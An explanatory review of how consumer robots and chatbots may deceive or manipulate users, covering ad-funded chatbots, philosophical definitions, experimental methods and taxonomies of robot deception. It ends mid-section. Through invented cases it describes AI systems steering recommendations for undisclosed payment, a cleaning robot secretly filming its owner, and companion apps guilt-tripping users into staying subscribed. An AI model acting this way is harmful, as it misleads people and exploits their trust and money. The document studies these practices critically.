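# Deception and manipulation by consumer robots and chatbots: definitions, research methods and differences in user vulnerability

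## What are consumer-facing AI systems, and what has to be told apart?

Consumer-facing AI systems are products that let the public talk with a machine. They include robots in homes, shops and care homes, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, shopping assistants, and companion apps. Firms can use these products to inform and help people, but also to mislead them or steer what they buy and believe. Philosophers, psychologists, roboticists and consumer lawyers all study both practices, but they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

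An invented case shows why lying, deception and manipulation need to be distinguished. A customer asks the chatbot on a shop's website to recommend a kettle. The chatbot recommends one model, and everything it says is true: the kettle boils a litre in under three minutes, has a three-year guarantee, and got five stars from most buyers. It doesn't mention that the maker pays the shop for every such recommendation. The customer buys the kettle. Did the shop lie to her, deceive her, manipulate her, or just make an ordinary sale?

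### The systems and how they earn money

The payment is what makes the case suspicious, so it helps to know who pays whom for the real products.

General chatbots answer questions on any subject. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company earns money from subscriptions, business customers, developer fees and, since February 2026, advertising. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads appear only on the two cheapest tiers, Free and Go, and are labelled, kept separate from the answer and have no influence on it. For example, someone on the free plan who asks for help choosing a mattress may see an ad beside the answer because of that question (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*). On OpenAI's account, then, advertisers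 pay for space beside the recommendation, whereas in the kettle case money influences the recommendation itself.

ChatGPT's advertising revenue is growing fast. It had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, a seasonal peak that may not last.

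Other firms handle advertising differently. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the official documents of six AI products as of May 2026. Google places ads around its AI search summaries and, in some markets, within them. Microsoft's Copilot shows ads below the answer, with a line that explains their connection to the conversation. Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented system that auctions ad space inside the generated text. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies may not disclose everything they do.

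Shopping assistants help people find, compare and buy products, usually in one shop, which earns money when they buy. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). In November 2026, Amazon began to let some US customers order by text message. A text has room for only a few products, so those the assistant names get nearly all the attention. Amazon has not said whether advertisers will be able to pay for a place in these messages (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*).

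A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant. These apps typically earn money from subscriptions and in-app purchases, which gives the company a reason to keep users attached and talking. A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. A household that buys one pays for the machine and sometimes also for a subscription. In a shop or care home, the operator pays for the robot, not the person who talks with it. The operator may want sales or calm residents, which may not match what that person wants.

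Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between how likely a system is to recommend a product with a commercial intervention in place and how likely it would have been without it. Suppose a shop's chatbot would have recommended a kettle to 30 in 100 customers anyway, but recommends it to 50 in 100 once the maker pays. The influence is then 20 percentage points, even if everything the chatbot says about the kettle is true. If the payment doesn't change how often the chatbot recommends the kettle, the influence on its choice is zero. The customer can't tell from the reply whether the payment made a difference. The definition also covers platforms that favour their own goods, and outsiders who tamper with product descriptions to get their own products recommended more often.

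### Six words for influence

Six words recur throughout the research. The table gives a plain meaning for each, with an example from the same shop.

| Word | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Stating what one believes to be false so that someone will believe it | The shop has its chatbot promise a guarantee that the shop knows does not exist |
| Deception | Causing a false belief, with or without a false statement | "Nobody has returned this kettle", which is true because it went on sale an hour ago |
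| Rational persuasion | Influence through relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine | The chatbot sets out prices and boiling times and links to the tests |
| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning | "A parent who cared about safety wouldn't hesitate" |
| Nudging | Arranging a choice so that one option is easier or more prominent, while the others stay open | The page preselects the kettle that uses least electricity |
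| Coercion | Forcing a choice by taking away the acceptable alternatives | The shop withholds a refund it owes until the customer buys the kettle |

The shop did not lie under the usual definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes the traditional view that a liar must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to another person and intend that person to believe it. The shop believed what its chatbot told the customer about the kettle, and leaving something out is not making a statement. Some writers count withholding information as lying when the aim is to deceive, but their definition then no longer distinguishes lying from intentional deception.

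Deception is a stronger charge here, because it doesn't require saying anything false. The Encyclopedia repeats an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a misleading truth of this kind a palter. Silence can deceive too. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception requires that someone form a false belief or keep one they would otherwise have dropped. Whether the shop deceived the customer therefore depends on what she believed. If she took the recommendation for impartial advice, and the shop kept quiet so that she would go on thinking so, there is a good case that it deceived her. If she assumed all along that shops recommend whatever pays them best, she had no false belief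 about the shop's motives.

Authors disagree on whether deception requires intent. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, describes it roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs, while others allow that people can deceive by accident. The disagreement matters in practice for machines, since a chatbot can mislead a user without anyone at the company intending it.

The kettle recommendation may have been manipulation, even though the facts it gave were relevant and easy to check. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which supplies facts and sound reasons and leaves the person to weigh them. The customer could not weigh the undisclosed payment, which bears on how far to trust the choice of this kettle over the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia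 of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) suggests that accurate advertising seems less likely to manipulate than other kinds, but that the selection of facts might still do so. Writers who think that manipulation must be hidden will see the undisclosed payment as the central issue. Others point to guilt trips and nagging, which are done openly and which most people would still call manipulation.

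The best reason to judge a chatbot's promotional reply more strictly than a poster with the same words seems to be that the reply is presented as the answer to a request for advice. The defence that such a reply is ordinary selling does have respectable support. The philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anybody, although the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire".

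Nudges, a term Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced for gentle influences meant to help people choose better, raise a related problem. Defenders often argue that some influence is unavoidable, since a shop has to show one kettle first. The Encyclopedia responds that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Researchers and regulators call a design a dark pattern when it steers users towards choices that serve the firm against the users' own interests.

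These definitions are still disputed, and the six words overlap. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation, whereas many philosophers contrast persuasion with manipulation. Two studies of "manipulation" may therefore have counted different things.

### What the user brings

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to a machine. A robot whose eyes follow a visitor encourages it, as does a chatbot that writes "I love this kettle". The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned businesses that people may trust a chatbot more when it uses personal pronouns and emojis, and may come to think that it understands them and is on their side. The agency also names automation bias as a source of undeserved trust, since people may believe a machine's answers too readily because a machine seems neutral. The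 two can combine when a customer takes a shop's chatbot for both a friendly adviser and an impartial machine.

Susceptibility is how likely a given tactic is to shift a person's belief or choice. Vulnerability also includes how exposed the person is to the tactic and to harm from it. Suppose Ana falls for every "only two left" message but shops online twice a year and has money to spare. Ben ignores most such messages, but he is in debt and spends three hours every night with a companion app that sends them. Ana is more susceptible to false urgency, yet Ben may well be more vulnerable. Researchers can rank people by susceptibility by showing everyone the same message once, but this doesn't measure the nightly exposure and debt that put Ben at risk.

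### How researchers find an effect

According to Constantin, Amazon's chief executive has told investors that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who do not. The assistant may have made them spend more, or people who were already going to place a large order may be more likely to use it. The figure is consistent with both explanations.

An experiment with a control group can help separate a chatbot's effect from differences between the people who use it. The control group goes through the same procedure without the chatbot. Random assignment, such as by coin toss, spreads big spenders and cautious shoppers roughly evenly between the groups. If the groups later differ, the likely explanations are the chatbot or luck.

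The effect a study measures depends on what its control group receives. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, some participants discussed a topic with an AI model that argued for one side, while the control group read information cards that the researchers had also slanted. The comparison therefore measures what the conversation adds to one-sided information, not the effect of one-sided information itself. The gap between the groups might have been larger if the cards had been balanced.

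The same study distinguishes propensity from efficacy. Propensity is how often a system uses manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics in a message, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. Efficacy is how often people's beliefs or actions change after the interaction, compared with a control group. Researchers can measure propensity by reading transcripts, but they need human participants to measure efficacy.

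When testing a question directly would be cruel or impractical, researchers often use a vignette study, in which people judge a described scenario instead of living through it. Participants might read that a care robot tells a woman with dementia that her dead husband is at work, and then rate how deceptive or justified this was. Vignette studies are cheap and let researchers change one detail at a time. However, people's judgments of a written scenario may differ from how they would react with the robot in the room.

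Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 200 shoppers to two groups of 100. One group uses a chatbot that promotes the sponsored kettle, and 40 people buy it. The other group browses an ordinary list, and 20 buy it. If the chatbot made no difference, the same 60 people would have bought the kettle in either group. In that case, if the researcher repeated the random assignment many times, a gap of 20 buyers or more would appear less than once in 200 times. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce a gap at least as large less than 5% of the time, so this result is significant. With only 20 people in each group and the same proportions, 8 buyers against 4, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The smaller study's result would not be significant, but it would not show that the chatbot has no effect. Significance also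 does not measure importance, because with millions of users even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

Many studies report the size of an effect as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the chatbot group 40 people bought the kettle and 60 did not, so the odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. In the other group they are 20/80, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean the chatbot group bought the kettle less often.

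The chatbot group had exactly twice as many buyers, not 2.7 times as many. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of buyers when the outcome is rare, but the two differ more when it is common. If 90 people had bought the kettle in one group and 80 in the other, the odds ratio would be 2.25, even though the first group had only one eighth more buyers.

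## When does a social robot deceive its user?

Researchers must define deception before they can count instances of it in an experiment. Robot deception is hard to define because robots can mislead people with their eyes, fur or silence as well as their words, and because philosophers disagree about whether a machine can deceive anyone.

Three invented cases illustrate the disagreement. Edith has dementia, and her care home gives her a furry robot seal. She believes it is alive and worries that nobody has fed it, although the maker and the staff only wanted to calm her. Omar's cleaning robot, a plain plastic disc, secretly films his flat and sends the footage to its maker. Lena tells her companion robot that she has lost her job. It lowers its head and says it is sad. Lena knows it is a machine but still feels a little better.

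### Danaher's three kinds

The philosopher John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) sorts robot deceptions by what the misleading signal is about, and much of the later literature starts from this classification. In external state deception, the robot misrepresents something outside itself, as when a diagnostic robot exaggerates a patient's illness to sell her treatment. In superficial state deception, it signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it uses a signal to conceal one that it has. The usual example of this last type, from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and her colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

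Superficial state deception covers a robot's apparent capacities as well as its apparent feelings. A robot whose eyes follow a visitor but can't see may count, and so may Lena's robot if it isn't sad. But Danaher defines this category only so he can argue that most of what falls under it isn't deception.

Under Danaher's general definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to such signals, and does so to serve an ulterior end, whether its own or somebody else's. He built this definition on an account by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell that dealt only with speech, and extended it to gestures and appearance. Isaac and Bridewell pointed out that different conversations have different rules. If a friend asks what you thought of her poem, you can reply that she must have put a lot of work into it without breaking the rules of polite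 conversation. Danaher also recommends asking whose motives the signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with letters that Cyrano wrote in another man's name.

Omar's cleaner is hard to classify under this definition, which requires a signal. If the robot had eyes on a screen and shut them whenever it stopped cleaning, but kept filming, it would clearly be deceptive. A blank disc that films doesn't seem to signal anything. Danaher counts physical appearance as a signal, so he could reply that a machine that looks blind signals that it can't see, though this stretches the meaning of "signal".

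### Is the robot's sadness false?

Danaher excuses most superficial signals because of a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. If a robot consistently acts as though it has a feeling, people are justified in treating the feeling as genuine for ethical purposes, without looking for an inner fact to confirm it. This is a claim about evidence, and it doesn't commit him to reducing sadness to sad behaviour.

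He argues that no other evidence of feelings outranks behaviour. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can only go by what he does. He sees no reason to call a dog's whimper genuine and a robot's fake just because only the dog has living tissue. He doesn't think having a brain settles the matter either, because some people have far less brain tissue than usual and behave much like everyone else, and nobody concludes that their feelings are fake. Where doubt remains, he thinks it is better to extend moral concern to too many beings than to too few.

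People can still misread a robot. Painted eyes don't show that it can see, so someone in doubt could check whether it can describe her clothes or follow her round the room. Danaher judges a robot's professed affection by whether its behaviour is consistent and how complete it is. If the robot professes affection and then acts against its owner's interests, he considers it a false friend, because its behaviour is inconsistent. If it professes affection but does little else that a friend would do, he considers its affection unsophisticated but not false. A user whose robot expresses sadness about her job might therefore notice whether it asks about the job the following week, or whether it expresses just as much sadness about a lost umbrella.

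Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that no one can use this test to determine when superficial state deception occurs. To decide whether the robot behaves consistently and completely enough, Lena has to compare it with a being whose sadness is not in doubt. But she also needs to know which behaviours to compare and how closely they must match, and she can't learn this from behaviour alone. In Musiał's example, B shows every sign of loving A but won't marry, and A concludes that the love is a pretence. If B had married A and then become much less affectionate, A might have believed the love was real. Or suppose A leaves, and B behaves exactly the same way towards C, who never doubts B's love. A and C have seen the same behaviour but drawn opposite conclusions, so each must have relied on some explanation of why B acts that way.

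Ethical behaviourism was originally meant to decide whether robots deserve moral consideration. For that purpose, Smids (2020) argues in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, the theory is strongest when people infer the best explanation of a robot's behaviour, but they then can't stay neutral about what goes on inside it. According to Musiał, Danaher has since accepted that such inferences are legitimate and that inner states matter. He still maintains that behaviour is the only evidence we have of them.

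The criticism is hard to answer in Lena's case. If the makers wrote a rule that produces an expression of sadness whenever a user reports bad news, that rule would explain the robot's words better than sadness does, however polished the performance became. Danaher could answer that the rule is also behaviour, since his earlier work, as Musiał notes, counted observable brain activity as behaviour. But if people may read the robot's program, little remains of the idea that outward signals are enough. A robot that gets its replies from a language model has no single rule that explains them, so the best explanation is harder to find.

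### Why secret filming might be betrayal

Danaher judges hidden state deception much more harshly. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as a sale, from thick ones, such as family and friendship. A shared history and a sense of belonging hold a thick relation together, and the people in it owe each other loyalty. Betrayal breaks that bond by giving someone good reason to rethink what the relation meant. It typically involves a third party, as in an affair.

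He thinks that a person and a robot can have a thick relation. Companies sell some robots as companions and carers, and a robot that spends its days with someone and laughs with her can form the same bond. If it then secretly records her for somebody else, it betrays her. He ordinarily allows deception that serves a greater good, but a duty of loyalty is harder to override. The manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the robot was loyal to the manufacturer all along, because the shared history is between the robot and its user.

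This doesn't help Omar much. Danaher's examples of thin relations are a self-driving car and a robot that makes coffee in a café, and a cleaning robot seems closer to those than to a friend. Its maker may deceive Omar and invade his privacy without this counting as betrayal.

Danaher also finds it ironic that, on his view, spying by a companion robot is especially bad only if the robot's friendly signals were not deceptive. Otherwise, he says, there was no real relationship to betray. That seems too strong, because a swindler who befriends a widow for her savings betrays her even though the friendship was always fake. A company that sells a robot as a friend also invites trust, whether or not the robot feels anything, so the case for special protection could survive without ethical behaviourism. Whether users would feel betrayed is an empirical question, and *Human perceptions of social robot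 deception behaviors* notes that few studies have informed the debate.

### Sætra's objection

In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) rejects the separation of superficial from hidden states. He argues that when a robot signals something it lacks, it also conceals something about itself. A robot that holds its chin and appears to ponder a question hides that it could answer at once. A robot that fakes empathy hides its lack of empathy, and one that fakes pain hides that nothing can hurt it. He counts both kinds as deception and thinks both can amount to betrayal.

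The pondering robot is a good example because it pretends and conceals with the same gesture. The faked empathy is less convincing, because Danaher's hidden states are capacities the robot has, and a lack of empathy isn't a capacity. The distinction is also useful in practice. If Lena did believe her robot was sad, someone could correct her by explaining how it works, but explaining the camera to Omar would still leave the maker with his footage.

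Sætra prefers to classify deceptions by their effect on the person. In full deception, someone believes, consciously and subconsciously, that the machine is a human, an animal or something else that it is not. Edith is an example. In partial deception, someone knows that it is a machine but can't help reacting as if it were alive, as Lena does. He compares partial deception with the finding that people behave better near a poster of a pair of eyes.

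Partial deception may not be deception, since Lena has no false belief, or none that she would admit to. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, drew the opposite conclusion from the same automatic reactions. They argued that because these reactions don't depend on beliefs, they don't depend on false ones. Sætra has a different worry, about trust in general. People respond to a sad face because such signals have usually been worth responding to. If machines exploit the response often enough, people may learn to distrust the signal, even when it comes from another person. He presents this as a possibility that still needs research.

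His two categories leave out Omar altogether. Omar never took the cleaner for anything but a machine, and he has no feelings about it.

### Who gains from the deception?

Roboticists have been more willing to see deception as useful. Shim and Arkin (2013), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (human-robot interaction), classified robot deception along three dimensions. The robot deceives either a human or something else, such as an animal or another robot. It does so for its own benefit or for the benefit of the one it deceives. It deceives either through its physical form or through more complex behaviour. Combining these options gives eight types.

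Four of the eight have a human target:

| | Through physical form | Through behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| For the robot's benefit | A soft robot changes colour to blend into its surroundings | A poker-playing robot fakes the nervous signs of a bluff |
| For the human's benefit | A robot seal's fur and shape comfort a patient | A rehabilitation machine understates how hard a patient is pushing, so that she pushes harder |

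The other four have the same structure but a non-human target. The researchers were mainly interested in deception that benefits the person deceived. On her project page, *Robot Deception*, Shim compares it to a white lie such as "you look great today!"

The scheme has a serious gap for consumer products. It has only two possible beneficiaries, the robot and the one it deceives, but the firm that sells the robot may be the one that gains. Neither Omar nor his cleaner gets anything from the footage. One of the original examples already has this problem. The roboticists classed a robot sheepdog as deception for the benefit of the deceived, although the sheep presumably gain less than the shepherd. Adding the seller as a third possible beneficiary would raise the number of types from eight to twelve.

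### Does deception need a deceiver?

Sætra holds that a robot, strictly speaking, cannot deceive. It is a tool people use to deceive other people, like an elaborate costume at a masquerade. On this view, someone is responsible even for behaviour nobody could have predicted, because someone chose to make the robot unpredictable. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, also do not blame the robot. They describe an experiment in which researchers said that their robots had deceived an observer about the robots' route, although a programmer had written the deceptive moves by hand.

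This leaves open whether anyone has to intend the deception. Carson's rough definition, intentionally causing false beliefs, implies that someone must. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, define deception more narrowly, as intentionally causing the false belief that a robot is a real human or animal. In their example, Paro, a robot seal that therapists use with older people, involves no deception because it can comfort its users without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal. Few products would count as deceptive by this standard, since few people mistake a robot for a person or a pet for long.

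Sharkey and Sharkey reply that a false belief in the user is enough for deception, even if nobody intended it. The viceroy butterfly deceives birds without intending to, because it has the markings of the monarch, which birds avoid because they know it is inedible. Some care homes give toy dolls to residents with dementia. Many residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, and some try to feed it or give up their own bed so that it can sleep, although the toymaker didn't mean to deceive anyone. In their view, a person who believes that a robot loves her is likewise deceived, whatever its designers intended.

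According to Sharkey and Sharkey, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people who imagine a relationship with a robot deceive themselves. He considered this wrong in itself because it violates a duty to see the world as it is, and he thought designers who encourage the illusion also act unethically. Sharkey and Sharkey would instead judge each deception by its likely effects, and they accept that a robot seal can improve a patient's well-being. They also hold developers partly responsible for harmful false beliefs that the developers should have foreseen.

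If deception requires only a false belief and not intent, a toddler who thinks the vacuum cleaner is angry with her seems to have been deceived, and the word no longer implies that anyone did anything wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey can accept this because they treat whether deception occurred and whether it was wrong as separate questions. Requiring intent creates a bigger problem where companies are concerned, because a firm can excuse itself by saying that it only meant to entertain, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise.

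Another philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, describes the illusion as a performance that designer, user and machine create together, according to Sharkey and Sharkey. He doesn't locate the deception in either the designer's mind or the user's. A magician and an audience also create an illusion together, and the audience may know that it is a trick and enjoy it. On this view, whether a robot misleads anyone depends on who is watching and in what setting. Engineers can admire a robot's tears, but a frightened child alone with the robot may not realise that the tears are an illusion.

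Carli, in *Social robotics and deception*, objects to the comparison with magic because the user isn't just playing along with her own imagination. People do tend to see human traits in objects, but developers also add those traits deliberately, for example by making a robot clumsy so that users feel it needs their help. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, go further and call social robots fundamentally deceptive. They doubt that telling people how a robot works is enough, since people may know the facts and still be unable to resist responding socially. If they are right, even engineers are less protected from deception than the comparison with magic suggests.

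### Levels instead of a yes or no

In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) propose a scale of deception rather than a single verdict. They look at what a system claims about itself through its words, appearance or behaviour. It can claim to be humanlike, to act on its own goals, and to have a self with feelings and a lasting identity. They present the framework as a preliminary draft and have not yet tested it on users.

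At Level 0, the system claims no human qualities. An ordinary robot vacuum belongs here even if its owner gives it a name, because the owner supplies the personality. At Level 1, the system has humanlike features but says that it is only a machine. At Level 2, it talks as though it had goals of its own and doesn't correct users who read more into it. At Level 3, it claims emotions, desires or an enduring self. A vacuum that announces "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3 with that one sentence. If it then adds that it was joking and is only a robot, it drops to Level 1.

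Babel and colleagues recommend Level 1 for most products. They would allow Level 2 where it helps if users believe the machine has agency, perhaps in teaching or exercise coaching, and Level 3 only in extreme cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until help arrives. All levels would require the user's informed consent. They place the companion app Replika at Level 3 because it tells users that it loves and misses them.

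The scale is useful to designers because they can apply it to a script before anyone has used the product. However, the boundaries between its levels are less clear than they look. An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" is given as an example of Level 2, although claiming to have beliefs is supposed to mark Level 3. The drop to Level 1 after a correction is also lenient. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that reminders stop people from becoming attached to a robot, and Sætra defines partial deception as the reaction that remains when a person already knows the truth.

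### The three cases under each definition

| Definition | Edith's seal | Omar's cleaner | Lena's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher: a signal violates expectations for an ulterior end | Probably no deception about its affection | Hidden state deception, if its blank look counts as a signal | No deception, if the rest of its behaviour fits |
| Shim and Arkin: target, benefit, means | For her benefit, mainly by physical form | No suitable type, since the maker benefits | For her benefit, by behaviour |
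| Sætra: effect on the person | Full deception | Neither full nor partial | Partial deception |
| Carson: intent required | No | Yes, if the maker meant him not to know | No, unless someone wanted her to believe it |
| Sharkey and Sharkey: false belief is enough | Yes | Yes, if he believes it can't film | No, as long as she doesn't believe it |
| Sorell and Draper: intentionally passes for a real human or animal | No, since nobody intended her belief | No | No |
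| Coeckelbergh: a joint performance | Yes, if she can't tell that it is one | Hard to apply, since he sees no performance | Perhaps an illusion she knowingly shares |
| Babel and colleagues: what the system claims | Level 0 or Level 3 | Level 0 | Level 3 |

Whether the seal deceives Edith depends on facts about her mind. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of earlier studies, therefore covers how these users perceive a robot as well as how it is designed. Danaher's theory works better for the seal's affection than for Edith's belief that it needs food. Anyone who watched the seal for a day would see that it never eats, but dementia can make it hard to watch for that long and remember the result, so a test that relies on the user's checking suits her badly. The levels don't fit the seal either, because it looks like an animal and doesn't speak, which suggests Level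 0, but it also seems to express feelings, which suggests Level 3.

Omar probably has the strongest complaint of the three, but several of the definitions miss it, partly because they were designed for machines that seem alive, and a plain disc is hardly a social robot. A low level on Babel and colleagues' scale is therefore not evidence that a product is honest, since a firm could remove every humanlike feature from a robot and leave the camera in.

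Lena's case looks the most innocent, but it changes if the robot expresses sadness only when she tries to cancel her subscription. That would be inconsistent behaviour by Danaher's standard, and it would serve the company's interests. Lena might not believe that the robot is sad, yet keep paying because she feels guilty. The problem would then be the robot's effect on her behaviour more than on her beliefs.

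## When does a chatbot manipulate its user?

Philosophers usually call it manipulation when Lena's robot keeps her paying by making her feel guilty, and a chatbot can make a user feel guilty in the same way using only words.

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what makes them manipulative. Some define it by what the person fails to notice, others by what the influencer was trying to do, and others by the choice the person ends up making. These usually occur together when the influencer is a human salesman but often don't when it is a chatbot, because a chatbot can write a sentence that nobody at the company planned or has read.

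### Influence that stays hidden

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They think the harm to her autonomy is deeper than any loss of money. Suppose a shop's chatbot detects that a customer spends more when she is tired, and sends her offers only after midnight. She doesn't know why the offers arrive so late, so the shop is manipulating her.

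Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In a case he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, considers dangerous. Mike openly tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, a marketing expert who knows why she sees so many advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. The advertisements still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

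Klenk also objects that this definition makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under it, a salesman who plays on a car buyer's pride stops manipulating her once she notices, whatever he does next. Governments might then prefer to train buyers to be more alert instead of restraining sellers. Defenders can answer that the salesman still attempted manipulation, but that answer doesn't cover Zaire, who noticed everything and was influenced anyway.

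Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. Janice's case fits neither description well, because Mike took away none of her options and she cancelled out of guilt rather than agreement. It seems more sensible to use covertness only as a rough indicator, as Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) do in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. In their view, more covert influence is usually more manipulative, but guilt trips are an exception.

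A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden must also specify what is hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) suggests that it could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the message was produced. If hiding how a message was produced were enough, every unlabelled AI-written message would be manipulative, even one that gave a correct train time.

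### Leading someone into a mistake

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the manipulator's intent. In Klenk's summary, a manipulator tries to make someone violate a norm for beliefs, desires or emotions. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A scammer who poses as a relative in trouble is trying to create a false belief, and a designer who scripts "Leaving already? I thought you cared" for a companion app is trying to create undeserved guilt. Akbulut and colleagues use Noggle's phrase "faulty mental state" for the result of manipulation. Noggle later widened his account to any intended mistake so that it would also cover pressure, which works when people give in against their better judgment.

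Mike is a problem for this definition too. He thinks Janice ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents, so he isn't trying to give her an emotion he considers unsuitable. If we judge mistakes by the manipulator's own standards, as Noggle did in his early work, Mike didn't manipulate her. Barnhill would judge by Janice's interests instead.

For chatbots, the bigger problem is that there may be no intention to manipulate. Klenk gives the example of A/B testing, in which a website shows visitors different versions of a page and can automatically keep whichever sells more. That version may contain a dark pattern that nobody asked for. A companion app could similarly test a thousand ways of saying goodbye and keep the one that gets the most users to stay. The firm wanted users to stay, but it may never have considered whether staying was a mistake for them.

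### Not caring about the person's reasons

By Klenk's own definition, someone manipulates a person if he aims to make her do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method shows her any reasons she may have to do so. He called this careless influence in 2021, but later preferred "indifference" because manipulators can plan very carefully. A firm that uses test results to choose its goodbye message meets both conditions, even if nobody meant to trick users. Klenk thinks Mike meets them too, although Mike might say that his fear was a reason and that he was showing it to Janice.

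To apply the definition, Klenk asks whether a firm would have used the same method even if it had shown users no reasons. The meditation app Headspace, for instance, sends messages reminding people to be mindful. These are manipulative if the designers only wanted people to open the app more often, but not if they chose the messages because they show users why mindfulness is worthwhile. The wording may be identical in both cases, so Klenk doubts that anyone can reliably recognise manipulation from text alone. For example, "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

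By this standard, much ordinary selling is manipulative. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat the word as a criticism. He suspects, for instance, that parents often manipulate small children permissibly. He also argues against an older theory that places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, pointing out that dressing up for a job interview is neither persuasion nor coercion, yet doesn't look like manipulation. But a candidate who wears a suit because suits work, and doesn't care whether it shows the panel any reason to hire her, seems to meet both of Klenk's own conditions, so the example is a problem for him too. His definition is useful for identifying firms that use whatever works, but a regulator would need another test to decide which of them to stop.

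### Choices the person would not stand by

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, compares what a person believes or does after reading an AI's statement with what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it. She doesn't have to be an expert or reason well. He calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her behaviour. Neither definition requires intent or hiddenness.

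Suppose a customer thinks there is a 70% chance that a kettle will last five years, and would say 80% after reading every test and review. A statement that lowers her estimate to 60% or raises it to 95% is deceptive, because it leaves her further from 80% than she started. A statement that raises it to 85% is not deceptive, because it leaves her 5 points away instead of 10. For choices, Tarsney asks whether the statement tends to make her pick something that she would, on informed reflection, consider worse than what she would have picked without it.

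This standard avoids the question of whether a chatbot has beliefs or intentions. It also means that nobody has to decide what is true or good for the customer. For example, Tarsney doesn't want an AI system to conceal evidence about vaccine side effects, even to persuade people of the justified view that vaccines are generally safe. He also wants stricter rules for AI than for people. A car maker may advertise its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one, and society tolerates this because buyers expect it and advertisers are no cleverer than buyers. But AI systems may become much better at misleading people with selected truths, and they can talk to millions at once.

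The definition gives odd results when a bad method leads to a good choice. If a chatbot frightens a customer into buying the same kettle she would have chosen after a week of research, it hasn't manipulated her by this definition. The definition also gives odd results for stubborn people. If a man would still believe that the earth is flat after seeing all the evidence, a chatbot that convinces him it is round has deceived him. Tarsney could accept this to avoid letting developers decide what people should believe, but it is a serious drawback. He also concedes that testing even one model directly against his standard would take thousands of hours of human work.

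### Can a trained model intend to manipulate?

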